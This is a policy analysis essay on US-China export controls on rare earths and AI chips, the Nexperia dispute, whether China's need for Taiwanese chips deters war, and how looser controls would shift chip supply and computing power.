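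Japan invested in the Australian mining company Lynas, which became the main producer of refined rare earths outside China, and paid for recycling and stockpiles. China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell from about 90% in 2010 to roughly 60% by the late 2010s. According to the Economist article *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*, the share has since risen to around 70% because demand grew faster than the new supply. Companies in competitive consumer markets probably won't pay extra for a safer source, though defense companies may.

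Cheaper Chinese supplies also hurt American efforts to diversify. The company that owned the Mountain Pass mine in California went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. The mine reopened under new owners in 2017 and by 2020 supplied about 15% of the world's rare earth oxide, but *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) notes that most of its concentrate went to China for processing. When shipments resumed in November 2010, Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) asked whether renewed trade would "lull the developed world back into dependence," and to a large extent it did.

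### The second cutoff of Japan

China tested Japan's preparations again on January 6, 2026, when it tightened its restrictions on sending Japan dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that Japan's forces might respond if China attacked Taiwan.

Japan's imports of raw dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, fell to 13 tons in the first half of 2026. That was 82% less than before the restrictions, according to Nikkei figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Yttrium imports fell 74%. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that China had sent no terbium, another magnet metal, since January, and had stopped shipping some tungsten and gallium products for months at a time.

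Japan's overall dependence had fallen since 2010, mostly because it found other sources of the more common rare earths. But almost nobody outside China refined the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium before 2025. In October, EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a yttrium shortage could disrupt Japanese car, defense and chip production within months. Chipmakers use yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching machines.

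China has restricted magnet exports to some countries more than others. Its exports of finished magnets to Japan were down 52% in July from a year earlier but only 17% in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China exported more magnets overall in the six months after its October 2025 truce with Washington than in the same months of any of the previous four years, though it distributed them unevenly. By punishing one customer and supplying the rest, Beijing gives most buyers less reason to pay for alternatives than it did in 2010, when its quotas hit everyone.

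### China's answer to the chip controls

Rare earths and related metals are also China's main leverage against American chip controls. In August 2023, Beijing began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in specialized chips, fiber optics and infrared sensors. At the time, China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 60% of its germanium. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

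Buyers have gotten around China's antimony ban, much as they have gotten around the American chip controls. Reuters reported in 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Gallium is harder to replace, because refiners extract tiny amounts of it while processing other metals. In October 2025, more than two years after China's first restrictions, the United States, Australia and Japan agreed to support a plant in Australia that could supply about a tenth of the world's gallium demand.

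In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages forced several car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan to pause production. China agreed in June to approve more licenses, and in July the United States let chip design software companies resume sales to China and said it would license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Another Economist article, *Trade restrictions v ingenuity*, presents the loosened chip controls as a sign that the rare earth restrictions were working, but predicts that the restrictions will backfire in the long term. The timing supports the first claim but doesn't prove it, because Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for permission to sell the H20.

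The dispute escalated that autumn. On September 30, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule could have reached thousands of Chinese subsidiaries that were not named on the list themselves.

China responded on October 9 with its broadest controls so far. It added five rare earths to its list, along with processing equipment and technology, and announced controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. This closely resembled the American rules on foreign products, except that the usual American threshold is 25%. Beijing would review sales for making advanced chips case by case.

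### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on October 30, 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. BIS expected the suspension to save exporters 245 license applications, according to the Federal Register (2025). Many sellers would probably have dropped an affected customer rather than apply, which may explain why the number seems small for such a broad rule.

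The Institute for Progress (IFP) had warned against giving up export controls to get rare earths, because success would encourage China to escalate again for further concessions. The truce partly supports this warning. The United States had introduced the Affiliates Rule to protect national security, and within six weeks was trading it for minerals. But China also gave up its strongest measure for the moment.

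The United States and China both extended their truce beyond November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold for two more months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China did the same with its October controls. China also extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium and other metals, to a slightly later date, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

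| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and other goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

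Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China still requires export licenses for seven metals, including dysprosium and terbium, so Beijing can slow deliveries without announcing anything. Beijing also uses the licenses to bargain with Europe. In October it offered to keep making approvals easier and asked European governments to help with Chinese companies' license applications in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

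Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

### Nexperia

The fight over Nexperia shows what can happen to a company that depends on both sides. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It makes many of its wafers in Europe, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too.

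On the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. A Dutch court then suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. China banned exports from the Dongguan plant on October 4, and later that month Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to the plant. Honda had to cut car production in North America because it lacked parts that cost very little.

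Both governments soon backed down. China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November 2025, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. But the two halves of the company stayed separate. The Chinese half had started looking for other wafer suppliers in the fourth quarter of 2025. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that its head said in September 2026 that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China. The head had an interest in reporting success, but Nexperia's Dutch management, on the other side of the dispute, makes a similar claim. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Dutch management sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in November, alleging that they had built a separate, competing supply chain. Wingtech denies wrongdoing.

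The split may become permanent. The officials whom the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia plan to ask investors about buying a stake. They deny Wingtech's claim that they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Nexperia's European and Chinese halves had depended on each other about as much as two parts of a company can. This didn't stop the Dutch or Chinese government from intervening, though the damage to carmakers probably helped persuade them to back down. The European half still has no full replacement for the Dongguan plant, but the Chinese half found new suppliers for simple wafers in only about a year.

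### New threats from Beijing

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and exempts technology already public through open-source releases. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

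These controls would give China much less leverage than rare earths do. Foreign users of Chinese AI mostly rely on models whose weights are already public, and they can switch to American ones. The draft controls could matter more to Chinese companies that want to move their technology or staff abroad.

A month later, on November 17, China's commerce ministry reacted angrily to the American rule on remote access to chips and said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In August, China had already retaliated for American measures against its companies by tightening export controls on drone parts and placing six US entities on a countermeasures list, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

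This time Beijing seems to have held back. A week after the threat, it extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban, and by early December it had apparently not announced any measure aimed at the remote access rule. It may be waiting for January, when both governments must decide whether to extend the truce again.

### When do buyers come back?

A simple calculation helps explain why some buyers returned to their old supplier and others didn't. A buyer should pay for an alternative if:

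**yearly chance of a cutoff × loss from a cutoff > extra yearly cost of the alternative**

Suppose a cutoff of magnets would cost a carmaker $50 million, and magnets from a safer source cost an extra $2 million a year. Switching makes sense if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 4%. A carmaker that puts the chance at 1% will stay with its old supplier, but if a first cutoff raises that estimate to 10%, it will switch. If the supplier then lifts the restriction and the estimate falls to 6%, the carmaker still won't return unless the supplier cuts its price. A cut that widens the price gap to $4 million a year would raise the threshold to 8%, and the carmaker would go back, though it would trust the supplier less than it did at the start.

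Rare earth buyers outside the defense industry behaved much like this carmaker. They went back to China because Chinese supplies were cheap, even though they had seen the risk in 2010. South Korean chipmakers had less reason to return to Japanese hydrogen fluoride because, once they had approved a local product, continuing to use it cost little extra.

The cost of an alternative depends most on how hard the product is to replace. Buyers of dysprosium had almost no alternative at any price. In chipmaking, cleaning and etching machines are probably more like hydrogen fluoride, since Chinese versions already work in many factories. Advanced lithography machines are more like dysprosium, so Chinese chipmakers would likely buy them again if they could.

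Subsidies lower the extra cost of buying a substitute, and they can keep the substitute in production after the restriction ends. South Korea and Japan both subsidized substitutes, but Japan's support didn't cover the price difference for most companies. The Soviet case shows that substitutes can fail when the funding stops. A government may also worry more about a cutoff than a company does, because a cutoff can hurt the whole economy or the armed forces. Beijing may therefore want Chinese companies to switch even when they would prefer to keep buying from Nvidia, which is roughly what happened with the H200.

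None of these cases suggests that lifting a restriction is enough to restore trust. Japan and South Korea came closest to restoring it, with new political leadership and a full return to the old licensing terms, but the hydrogen fluoride business didn't recover. European space agencies still pay to avoid American components. The truce between Washington and Beijing will probably reassure buyers even less, because a two-month extension gives a company no reason to abandon a supplier it has spent a year developing.

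Washington could make looser chip controls more reassuring by fixing them in a treaty or long-term contract, but it would then find it harder to threaten a cutoff. It needs buyers to think a cutoff is unlikely, so that they stay dependent, and Beijing to think one is likely enough to change its behavior. China has managed something like this with rare earths, by cutting off Japan while selling record amounts of magnets to the world. The United States would find it harder with chips because the buyers it wants to reassure and the government it wants to influence are both in China.

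## Does China's need for foreign chips make war over Taiwan less likely?

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the journalist Craig Addison with one version, in which the United States and its partners need Taiwan's factories so badly that they would help defend them. In a second version, China is deterred because a war would also cut off chips that Chinese companies need. Export controls matter mainly to this second version, because they affect how many of those chips China can buy and therefore how many it would lose in a war.

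### Attacking compared with waiting

A government that weighs gains against losses would attack only if:

**chance of winning × value of controlling Taiwan − cost of war > value of waiting**

The cost of war includes lost chips. The value of waiting covers everything Beijing expects from continued peace, including the chance of a political settlement or of a better moment to attack. Looser controls on AI chips would change at least three of these terms:

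| Term | Likely effect of selling China more AI chips | Temptation to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of war | Rises, because China has more supply to lose | Falls |
| Chance of winning | May rise, if the chips strengthen China's forces | Rises |
| Value of waiting | Rises, because China has less fear of falling behind in AI | Falls |

Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100, gives itself a 50% chance of winning, and expects losses of 70 from a war, including 5 from losing access to foreign chips. Attacking is then worth 50 − 70 = −20, so Beijing waits if waiting is worth 0. If looser controls triple the loss from chips to 15, attacking is worth −30. But if the imported chips also raise China's chance of winning to 60%, attacking is worth −20 again, no less attractive than before the controls were loosened.

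If there are no extra sales and Beijing expects to fall so far behind that waiting is worth −25, attacking becomes the better choice, even though Beijing still values it at −20.

In *Microchips and sneakers*, the political scientist Yuleng Zeng (2024) examines two opposing effects of trade between countries in general. Trade gives countries more to lose from a conflict, but it can also shift power between them. This tension is harder to resolve for chips than for sneakers because armed forces can use the computing power.

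### Sell the chips but not the machines

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published on Stratechery in February 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed a way to make China need Taiwan again. When Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Thompson had warned that the move would reduce TSMC's value as a deterrent. By 2025, he argued, China had learned to manage with SMIC's factories and Huawei's chips, while the American AI industry depended completely on Taiwan.

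The plan has four parts:

- **Chips:** Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best products, and TSMC could make chips for them, including for Huawei. Washington could offer this as part of a broader agreement with Beijing.
- **Equipment:** Washington would close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC and other Chinese foundries couldn't replace TSMC.
- **Older chips:** The government would subsidize American factories for the simpler chips in cars and appliances, which the United States also gets from Taiwan.
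- **Intel:** Broadcom or Qualcomm would take over Intel's processor design business at a nominal price and guarantee orders for its factories. The government would subsidize Nvidia chips made there. If Nvidia refused, the government would order Intel's own AI chips and let companies use them free for open-source work.

Thompson would also subsidize startups that had Intel make their chips, and shield AI models trained on American-made chips from copyright claims if their developers released the training data. These measures would take years to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. In the meantime, Thompson would try to keep the peace by making Taiwan indispensable to China.

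He admits that the plan "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI," but thinks that a large American lead would be dangerous too. In his account, China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop AI with great military value while China was cut off, waiting would no longer help China. An attack on Taiwan would also stop the supply of chips that the American lead depends on.

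In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make a similar argument but doubt that China's leaders see things this way yet. It is unclear whether Xi believes human-level AI is close. Chinese models were also only a few months behind American ones when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote, which seems a poor reason to start a war. The argument would be stronger if the gap widened quickly and Chinese leaders blamed the controls.

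McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, agree with Thompson that the controls have weakened the shield. They write that China now has to "bear in peacetime the costs" it would otherwise have suffered only in a war. The AI policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.

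China still has something to lose. Its companies can't freely buy TSMC's best AI chips, but they do buy processors for phones, cars and other products. TSMC reports that Chinese customers provided 11% of its revenue in 2024.

Unlike a surprise cutoff, a planned war also gives the attacker time to stockpile chips, because the attacker chooses the date. Installed chips would keep working, so the prospect of losing access to TSMC would deter China mostly because of the growth it would lose later. Chinese chip designers would lose more than Nvidia's customers would, because the designers would have to redesign their products for another factory.

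Events since 2025 have tested only part of Thompson's plan. Chinese companies wanted the H200, as he would have predicted, but Beijing kept most of the chips out of the mainland. Beijing might also limit Chinese companies' orders from TSMC if Washington allowed them. The defense bill now before Congress would tighten equipment controls, as Thompson wanted, but it would also bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

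### Does it matter what countries trade?

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that chokepoints deter war better than large volumes of trade do. Russia sold Europe huge amounts of energy but still invaded Ukraine, then found other buyers. The resources it could capture there, such as farmland and gas, stay useful to whoever holds the territory, but a chip factory does not, because it needs machines from the Netherlands, design software from the United States and chemicals from Japan. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo," after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

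China would gain little by capturing TSMC's factories if foreign suppliers stopped supporting them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that an occupier would also struggle to keep TSMC's engineers.

Needing chips might instead lead China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over AI. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and China's military seized TSMC's factories. In some games, China gained computing power by restarting production. But people playing a game about an AI race are likely to care a lot about computing power, so this is weak evidence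 of how real leaders would act.

Pham and Scholten's essay draws on their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which looks at international crises and whether they escalated. In the study, they use qualitative comparative analysis, recording which conditions were present in each case and looking for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. The method doesn't produce an effect size, such as a percentage fall in the risk of war. They conclude that complex production chains promote peace on the whole, and they use the chip industry as a detailed example.

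That finding is suggestive, but countries that build products together are often friendly already, so peace may explain the shared production as much as the reverse. A study of crises also can't show whether production ties prevent crises from starting. No past crisis threatened a supply chain as concentrated as today's chip industry's.

The older idea that trade volume itself reduces conflict has better statistical evidence. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* presents work by the economist Ling Feng and three colleagues, who used the spread of air freight as a natural experiment. Cheaper flights made trade much easier between Lithuania and Iraq, which are about 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but under 3,000 by direct air route. Germany and Norway gained little because they already had a short sea route. Since these differences come from geography, they help separate the effect of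 trade from the effect of friendly relations.

Feng and colleagues estimate that doubling trade between two countries reduces their chance of a military conflict by about 30%, for example from 2% to 1.4%. They got similar results from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

The 30% estimate is an average over many pairs of countries, and it implies that chip sales do little to prevent conflict. The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024. A year of H200 sales at the best quarter's rate would add $9.6 billion, or 1.7%. If the estimate also holds for small changes, that would reduce the chance of conflict by less than 1% of its existing level. Even the $50 billion a year that Jensen Huang once hoped to win in China would reduce it by only about 4%. The argument that selling chips helps keep the peace therefore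 has to rest on how hard the chips are to replace.

Wesseler (2024) comes closer to measuring that. It defines a country's dependence on a partner by how much the partner contributes to the country's real wages, counting inputs that pass through several industries. Greater dependence is associated with fewer sanctions and military disputes. This supports the idea that trade restrains countries when losing it would hurt them, though real wages are still far from a measure of chokepoints.

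Pham and Scholten would keep controls narrow, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, because they think broad controls push China to replace foreign suppliers. Thompson would accept that risk and restrict chipmaking equipment to hold back SMIC. Foreign machines would help China do without TSMC, just as they help it do without Nvidia.

Pham and Scholten assume that the danger of war is spread over the short and long term, but they acknowledge that anyone who expects war mainly in the next few years might prefer a technological lead now. They also cite assessments that China won't have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030, so a policy that makes China need TSMC until then could be useful even if it fails later.

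### Dependence without confidence

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that trade restrains a dependent country only while its leaders expect the trade to last. If they expect to lose it, dependence can push them toward war. This argument is known as trade expectations theory.

Suppose one country gains 10 from trade if it keeps access to a supplier but loses 30 if the supplier cuts it off, because it has built its economy around the imports. Another country depends on the supplier only a fifth as much.

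| | Gain if access lasts | Loss if cut off | Value of trade at a 90% chance of access | Value at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily dependent country | 10 | 30 | +6 | −6 |
| Lightly dependent country | 2 | 6 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

Greater dependence makes peace more valuable when access looks secure and less valuable when it doesn't. In this example, both countries would want to keep trading if the chance of continued access were above 75%.

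The classic case is Japan, which got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. Japan's reserves would have lasted perhaps two years, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia. But Washington imposed the embargo because Japan was already conquering its neighbors, so trade was only part of the cause. A podcast on the theory, *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War*, suggests that China could also go to war if it expected to be shut out of markets it needs, and names Taiwan as a possible target.

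But Japan could pump captured oil, while China probably couldn't run captured chip factories for long. Attacking Taiwan would make more sense as a way to deny chips to the United States than to obtain them for China.

Washington has reversed its chip controls several times since April 2025, which gives China less reason to expect lasting access. Suppose Chinese planners think an open market has a 5% chance of closing each year. The chance that it stays open for five years is then 77%. At 30% a year, that chance falls to 17%, which is too low to base an industry on.

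Economists can partly measure such expectations. In *Trade War and Peace*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2024) model American tariff policy as switching between states with certain probabilities, and infer from trade what exporters thought those probabilities were. Exporters didn't anticipate the 2018 trade war and at first expected it to end quickly. After 2020 they expected it to last much longer. If chip buyers behave similarly, a restriction that lasts several years will change their plans more than one that Washington soon lifts.

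Reversals can also make a cutoff less frightening. Chinese leaders have seen Washington lift restrictions in exchange for rare earths, so they have reason to think they could negotiate an end to the next cutoff. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought they had run out of such options. Washington's reversals have therefore probably weakened the trade's restraining effect without making China desperate, and Beijing has responded by limiting its purchases.

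### How much of the cost is chips?

A war over Taiwan would kill people, wreck factories and close shipping lanes, whatever happened to the supply of AI chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war that drew in the United States would cost the world about $10 trillion. Its estimates of lost output in the first year were:

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
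| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | About 10% | About 5% |

Such estimates depend heavily on how long the fighting lasts and who joins it. They include lost semiconductors, which account for much of the damage outside the war zone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* predicts that companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to produce anything and that replacing Taiwan's factories would take years. HCSS's *The cost of conflict* (2024) notes that Dutch chip companies rely on Taiwanese production and on sales to both Taiwan and China, so even those who control chokepoints in the chip supply chain would suffer.

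But looser controls could add only a little to China's losses by comparison. China's output was about $17.8 trillion in 2023, so a 16.7% loss would be about $3 trillion. If China bought $50 billion of American AI chips a year, losing them would add less than 2% to that, counting only the purchase price. If each dollar of chips supported five dollars of output, losing them would add $250 billion, or about 8%. If China were willing to lose $3 trillion, another $250 billion probably wouldn't change its mind.

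If Chinese leaders saw AI as vital to their power, chips could matter more than these figures suggest, but China would also gain more from depriving the United States of chips. Looser controls would leave that gain mostly intact, since American companies would still depend on Taiwan.

### Would Beijing accept the cost?

CFR argues that unification matters more to China than economic considerations. China wanted it long before Taiwan had a chip industry, and CFR thinks China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the consequences. McCallion likewise calls the silicon shield a weak deterrent, because Beijing may accept enormous losses if it thinks it would otherwise lose Taiwan for good.

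In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) reply that China's leaders have other important goals, including economic growth and stability at home. Beijing has tolerated Taiwan's separate government for decades despite calling the island a core interest. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't take Taiwan back even if the United States offered it, because it was full of counterrevolutionaries.

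Both arguments can be right in different circumstances. The damage a war would do to China is unlikely to deter Beijing if it thinks it must fight to prevent Taiwan's independence. That damage is more likely to matter when no crisis is forcing a decision and China can choose whether to attack now or wait. Even then, chips are only one consideration. In their 2024 essay, McKinney and Harris also list the weakening of the "One China" understanding between Washington and Beijing, slower Chinese growth, and American weapons programs that will mostly deliver in the 2030s.

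A blockade would avoid some of the costs of an invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and its stores of natural gas last less than two weeks, so a strict blockade could shut down chip production without damaging the factories. Beijing could restart production by letting ships through. It might also inspect ships and planes instead of stopping them all, and decide which customers got their chips. If China bought more from TSMC, it would have a stronger reason to prefer this kind of pressure to an invasion.

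Pham and Scholten concede that chokepoints work best against full-scale war. They argue that a blockade would still disrupt so many industries that other countries would have a strong reason to retaliate, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment. To deter Beijing this way, those countries would need to say in advance which actions they would punish and how China could get the penalties lifted. But they have already restricted much of that equipment in peacetime, so they have less left to threaten to withhold.

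### The threat to destroy TSMC

In a 2021 article, McKinney and Harris propose a more drastic deterrent. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that China would lose the chips even if it conquered the island. Sweden made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany during the Second World War.

The threat to destroy the factories works only if Beijing believes it. After a successful invasion, Taiwan's people would need the factories to earn a living, and destroying them wouldn't restore the island's independence. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically if China invaded, along with plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers. But a false alarm or sabotage could trigger the mechanism in peacetime and destroy the world's most important chip factories.

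They don't expect the threat to be enough by itself. It would accompany guerrilla resistance, economic sanctions and possibly missile strikes on SMIC's factories. Washington would also reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, which would make waiting more acceptable to China.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues against destroying TSMC, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles and losing the supply would help China during the war. It argues for a chip embargo instead. But the United States already imposed much of that embargo in 2022, so it has less left to threaten.

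Export controls have changed who would lose most if TSMC's factories were destroyed. In 2021, "Broken Nest" could call TSMC China's most important chip supplier. Today, destroying the factories would stop most of the world's supply of American-designed AI chips, while SMIC would still make Huawei's chips. Letting Chinese companies return to TSMC would make the threat to destroy the factories somewhat more effective against China, but it would do little to make that threat acceptable in Washington.

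### What the Arizona plants change

TSMC is building factories in Arizona, with encouragement from Washington, so that the United States has some supply outside Taiwan. By early 2025 the first plant was making 4-nanometer chips, the generation that Nvidia uses, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

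More American chip production would affect deterrence in two opposite ways. If the United States needed Taiwan less, it might be less willing to fight for it, which would raise China's chance of winning, as Pham and Scholten worry. But an attack would also do less damage to American AI, so China would have less to gain from one. American willingness to fight may fall only modestly, because the United States also has military and political reasons to defend Taiwan. McCallion sees an advantage in reducing American dependence on Taiwan, since the harm from a war with China would far exceed the value of the chips.

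The years before the Arizona plants are ready could be riskier than the years after. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a shrinking window in which an attack on Taiwan would still set American AI back badly. The same reasoning applies to controls that hold China back while those plants expand. But each new plant closes the window only a little, and the two expect politics to matter more to Beijing than chips. They also point to China's weak economy and corruption in its armed forces as reasons for Xi to wait.

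Pham and Scholten accept some production in Arizona as long as the wider supply chain stays spread among allies. They object to rebuilding the whole chain inside the United States, which would leave America with much less at stake abroad. Few companies could afford to rebuild it there. CFR expected the United States to rely on Taiwan for decades even if some production moved.

The effect of chip sales to China also depends on where the chips are made. TSMC made the licensed H200s in Taiwan, so buying them gave China a small reason to keep the island's factories running. If TSMC made China's chips in Arizona instead, Washington could still cut off the supply, and China would still lose it in a war with the United States. But the chips would give Beijing no reason to avoid a blockade of Taiwan if it expected Washington to tolerate one.

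## How would looser controls change who supplies chips and who holds computing power?

Selling China more H200s could make chip supply more concentrated while spreading computing power more evenly. The size of both effects depends on how many chips companies can make and which controls Washington loosens.

### One supply chain or two

While TSMC's production lines are full, a Chinese order mostly moves chips from one buyer to another and leaves Nvidia's share of world supply unchanged. Over several years, though, a bigger market could justify more factories, and more developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data center chips that Nvidia and its American rivals AMD and Intel released each year. They found that Nvidia's lead is shrinking, but not by enough to cause a major shift in the market. Even a successful American rival would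 do little to reduce concentration among foundries, since TSMC also makes the leading AI chips of AMD, Google and Amazon.

The controls encourage a second, still very small supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips, SMIC makes them and CXMT supplies memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's AI computing power, Huawei supplies about 2%. American companies could therefore take all of Huawei's customers and barely change supplier concentration worldwide, though this would transform the Chinese market.

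Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That is a gap of about 99 times, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its Chinese memory supply, its total memory would be 11 times its Chinese supply, and it could reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Loosening the controls on memory would therefore help the second chain far more than tightening the controls on Nvidia's chips, but it would also make that chain rely on South Korean memory.

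Chip sales probably wouldn't do much to stop the second supply chain from growing, either, because Chinese chipmakers already sell all they can make. IFP would keep powerful chips from China to preserve the American lead in the short term, and would bar all exports of immersion lithography machines to preserve it in the long term.

The likely effects differ by policy:

| Policy | Supplier concentration | Concentration of computing power among countries |
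|---|---|---|
| Sell China more chips, keep equipment controls | Unchanged or somewhat higher | Lower, within months |
| Sell China more equipment, keep chip controls | Lower, over several years | Lower, over several years |
| Tighten both | Little change at first | Higher |

### Shortages, prices and failures

A second supply chain eases the world's chip shortage if it uses factories that Nvidia couldn't have used. This is mostly true of SMIC's and CXMT's plants. Huawei has no AI chips to spare for export yet, but its production can still help foreign buyers, because a Chinese company that gets a Huawei chip may not compete with them for an Nvidia chip. The benefit is small because Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's.

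The effect on prices is harder to predict, because two supply chains duplicate research costs but could also compete with each other. Suppose developing a new generation of chips costs $10 billion. A single supplier that sells 5 million chips needs to recover $2,000 on each. If two suppliers each spend $10 billion and sell 4 million and 1 million chips, they need to recover $2,500 and $10,000 per chip. But Nvidia's profit margins are high enough that a capable rival could lower prices by far more than the extra $500. So buyers outside China might pay slightly more while Huawei sells only at home, and less if Huawei ever has good chips to export.

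A second chain in China also provides some insurance against a disaster at TSMC. If production in Taiwan stopped completely, a second chain that made 2% of the world's AI chips would leave the world with 2% of its normal supply. One that made 30% would help much more, though most of those chips might stay in China. The second chain also has a weak point, since SemiAnalysis found that Huawei relied on SMIC for all its high-volume chip production. SMIC and TSMC both use ASML's machines, so a long interruption at ASML would eventually reduce output in both China and Taiwan.

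China's second chip supply chain hasn't made its economy safe from semiconductor supply shocks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to them as the United States. The estimate traces chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, and models both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling. It covers the wider economy, so it doesn't show which country's AI companies would suffer more.

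### Who has the computing power now?

The United States has about 74% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, according to one widely cited estimate. This matches Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which put the US share at about three-quarters. Epoch AI added up the performance of known AI chip clusters located in each country, but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's total as of March 2025. It has since retired the dataset.

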